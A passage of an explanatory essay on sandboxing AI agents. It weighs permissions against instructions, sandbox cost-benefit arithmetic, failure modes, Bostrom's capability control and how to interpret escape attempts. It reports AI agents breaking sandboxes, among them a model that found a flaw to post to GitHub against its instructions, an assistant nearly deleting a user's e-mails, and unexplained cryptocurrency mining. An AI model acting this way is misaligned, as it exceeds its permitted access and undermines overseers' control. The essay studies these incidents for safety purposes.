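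However, developers can often limit permissions without isolating the system. Northeastern University's *AI has been stepping out of bounds. Should you be worried?* recounts how OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, nearly deleted a batch of e-mails belonging to Summer Yue, an AI safety specialist. She had not agreed to this and could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to her computer. This happened in ordinary use, not during development, but it shows how an instruction differs from a permission. The assistant was technically able to delete the messages whatever Yue told it. If its permissions had only let it move messages to a folder that emptied after 30 days, it could have tidied the inbox just as well, and she would have had a month to recover them.

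An isolated system can still make discoveries. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that designed quantum optics experiments using a simulation of his laboratory equipment. He wanted it to find complex forms of entanglement, a link between particles that makes their measurement results depend on each other. He thought the parts he allowed could produce at most nine dimensions of entanglement. A week later the program had found a design with ten. It had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn had never heard of, and his team developed the idea in several new directions. The program could only propose designs for people to examine. This example is favourable to isolation because the task needed nothing from outside the simulation.

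Whether a precaution is worth its cost depends on what the system could damage. Suppose a sandbox adds $2 to the cost of each run, an agent without one causes an accident once in 1,000 runs, and the sandbox prevents nine in ten of these accidents. It prevents 0.0009 accidents per run, so it pays for itself if the average accident costs more than about $2,200. The sandbox may not be worth having for an experiment on a spare computer, where the worst likely loss is a full disk and an afternoon's work, but it plainly is for an agent that can reach customers' data.

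If developers count only their own losses in this calculation, they will tend to restrict their systems too little. OpenAI would have borne the burden of a tighter sandbox, but much of the harm from the attack fell on Hugging Face and its users.

Inconvenience can also make a sandbox less secure. Babcock and colleagues worried that a sandbox would meet researchers' needs only up to a point, and that somebody would then break an essential protection to get past a limitation. They expected this if the sandbox did not work with researchers' usual tools or was too tedious to configure, so they advised its designers to test prototypes with AI researchers. OpenAI's package service was a milder case in which convenience weakened a barrier.

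### When the barrier fails

The main advantage of a restriction over an instruction is that a restriction, such as an operating system blocking a program from deleting a file, works whatever reward the program is pursuing. But sandboxes can also fail. IST describes an internal OpenAI model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent about an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one, and used it to propose a change publicly on GitHub.

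People also misconfigure sandboxes. Aanjhan Ranganathan, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said of the 2026 incidents that "someone, somewhere, did not configure the sandbox properly". This fits Anthropic's tests, where a misunderstanding left a connection open. It fits OpenAI's less well, because the agents there exploited flaws that nobody knew about. AISI deliberately ran its agents without any network sandboxing, which surprised the programmer Simon Willison more than anything else in the institute's account. Its runs are therefore evidence of what some agents do without a network barrier, not evidence that such barriers fail.

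A deeper objection is that developers who cannot foresee what a system will do may not foresee every way out of a sandbox either. A sandbox that blocks everything by default partly solves this, because developers need to list only what to allow. But it blocks only the kinds of route its designers thought of. The evolved circuit of 2002 picked up its signal from nearby computers through the air, and no list of permitted files and addresses would have prevented that.

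Sandboxes are less reliable against more capable systems. Babcock and colleagues thought people could probably repair the flaws that people are able to find, but they saw no reason to expect the repaired sandbox to withstand a system more intelligent than a person.

Even so, a barrier that eventually fails can give people time to stop a model, provided they are monitoring it. The model that was supposed to post only to Slack needed about an hour to get around that limit. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, an alert ten minutes into the attempt would have required staff to stop the model by the fortieth minute, about 20 minutes before it succeeded.

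IST found that all the incidents it examined, at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, shared three conditions: developers had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some route to the internet. At OpenAI, however, a monitoring tool did raise an alert in June, and staff let the test continue. In Northeastern University's article, Willison calls the lack of supervision the real scandal. That lack of supervision and the decision to continue after an alert both support the view that a sandbox needs someone ready to act when it comes under attack.

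A bad objective can also make an agent more likely to try to leave its sandbox, since an agent that can finish its task inside has less reason to look for a way out. Most of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board were unsolved. AISI now checks that each task has a legitimate solution, which should make its tests more accurate and its sandboxes easier to secure.

The fourth premise is therefore too strong. A restriction can work even when the system's objective is wrong, but it can also fail because of its own flaws, and a wrong objective makes failure more likely. This weaker claim still supports restricting a system's access before running it, but it does not justify running any system just because it is in a sandbox.

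### Bostrom's case for relying on alignment

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts that limits on a very advanced AI system are useful, but he regards them as a temporary aid at best and thinks that in the long run developers have to get the system's motivation right. He calls limiting what the system can do, for example by confining it, "capability control". Shaping its goals is "motivation selection", which is close to what researchers now call alignment.

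His reasons concern systems far more intelligent than people. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains in its account of the book that developers would need either kind of control in place before a system reached that level, because afterwards the system might have a decisive advantage over them. Reason's review of the book, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, adds that such a system would resist attempts to change its final goals, so developers might get only one chance to set them. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's reconstruction of the argument, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, calls capability control "ineffective", which goes further than calling it a supplement.

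Babcock and colleagues also see containment as temporary. They want to use it to test systems with more lasting safety properties, such as value learning, in which a system learns what people value and acts on it, and corrigibility, in which a system helps its developers find and correct its faults, or at least does not resist them. Based on experience with other software, they think developers are very unlikely to get these properties right at the first attempt. If so, developers will need containment for as long as they are still making mistakes with alignment.

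An extra layer of protection also reduces harm even if it is unreliable. Suppose one system in ten has harmful goals despite its developers' efforts, and all of these would do damage without a sandbox. A sandbox that stops 99 in 100 of them lowers the risk from one in ten to one in 1,000. If the systems are so capable that half of them get out, the risk is one in 20, which is far too high but still half the risk without a sandbox.

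This benefit depends on how developers respond to the sandbox. If it reassures them into running systems twice as likely to have harmful goals, the risk goes back to one in ten. Bostrom's warning is most useful here, as a reason not to let containment replace work on alignment. The cases cannot settle whether he is right about superintelligence, because none involved a system anywhere near that level. For the agents of 2026, the failures involved both alignment and containment, and improving either would probably have helped.

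### "Nothing bad happened" and "it tried to escape"

People misuse these early cases by being either very alarmist about them or too quick to play them down. IST complained in August 2026 that commentary on the incidents it examined had the same two faults.

A harmless outcome is weak evidence that the risk is small if a dangerous system would probably have produced the same outcome. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a system would do serious damage if it could. On a computer that holds nothing valuable, even a dangerous system might cause no serious harm in 99 trials out of 100. By Bayes' rule, one harmless trial then lowers the developer's estimate only from 20 per cent to 19.8 per cent. If a dangerous system would have done damage in half of all trials, one harmless trial lowers the estimate to about 11 per cent.

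The second kind of trial is more informative, but it puts something valuable at risk. Developers could get some of the same information by planting decoys, such as passwords that open nothing, and seeing whether the system uses them. A harmless outcome is still worth recording as evidence that this system can safely do this task with this much access, but it doesn't justify giving the system more access.

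An escape attempt does not by itself show that a system wanted freedom. A system can leave its sandbox because it wants to be free or because it has to go outside to finish its task, and the first steps look the same in both cases. The wording of some reports encourages readers to assume a wish for freedom. *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* describes the relaunching script as "the AI creating new instantiations of itself", which sounds like reproduction, although each copy apparently did nothing but wait for the next.

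A system's later actions can help show whether it valued freedom for its own sake or only as a means to complete its task. A system that valued freedom for its own sake should keep seeking access after finishing its task, but o1-preview stopped once it had the flag. IST concluded that the agents of 2026 were trying to complete the task, or appear to complete it, and were not pursuing any broader goal. The cryptocurrency mining by ROME, the Alibaba-affiliated team's coding agent, fits this pattern least well because it did not help with the agent's programming tasks. The cause of the mining is unknown.

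People who reject the story about freedom can make the mistake of treating the behaviour as innocent and therefore minor. Ranganathan said that AI "hasn't gone rogue" and compared it to a child who is confused about the rules. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, replied that the models had done things that would be felonies if a person did them. Comparing the behaviour to crime assumes some intention, which is the point in dispute. But he is right that the agents' lack of malice did not make things any better for the companies whose systems they entered. The security expert Bruce Schneier compares the behaviour to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted, which can cause serious harm without any ill will.

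An attempted escape is good evidence that a way out existed, that the system could find it, and that something in its task or training led it to look. Developers can act on this without knowing the system's goal. The goal matters more when they plan to give the system different work, because an agent that leaves only when it is stuck should be safer on easy tasks than one that leaves whenever it can. To find out which kind they have, developers could give it tasks it can finish inside the sandbox and count how often it still tries to leave.
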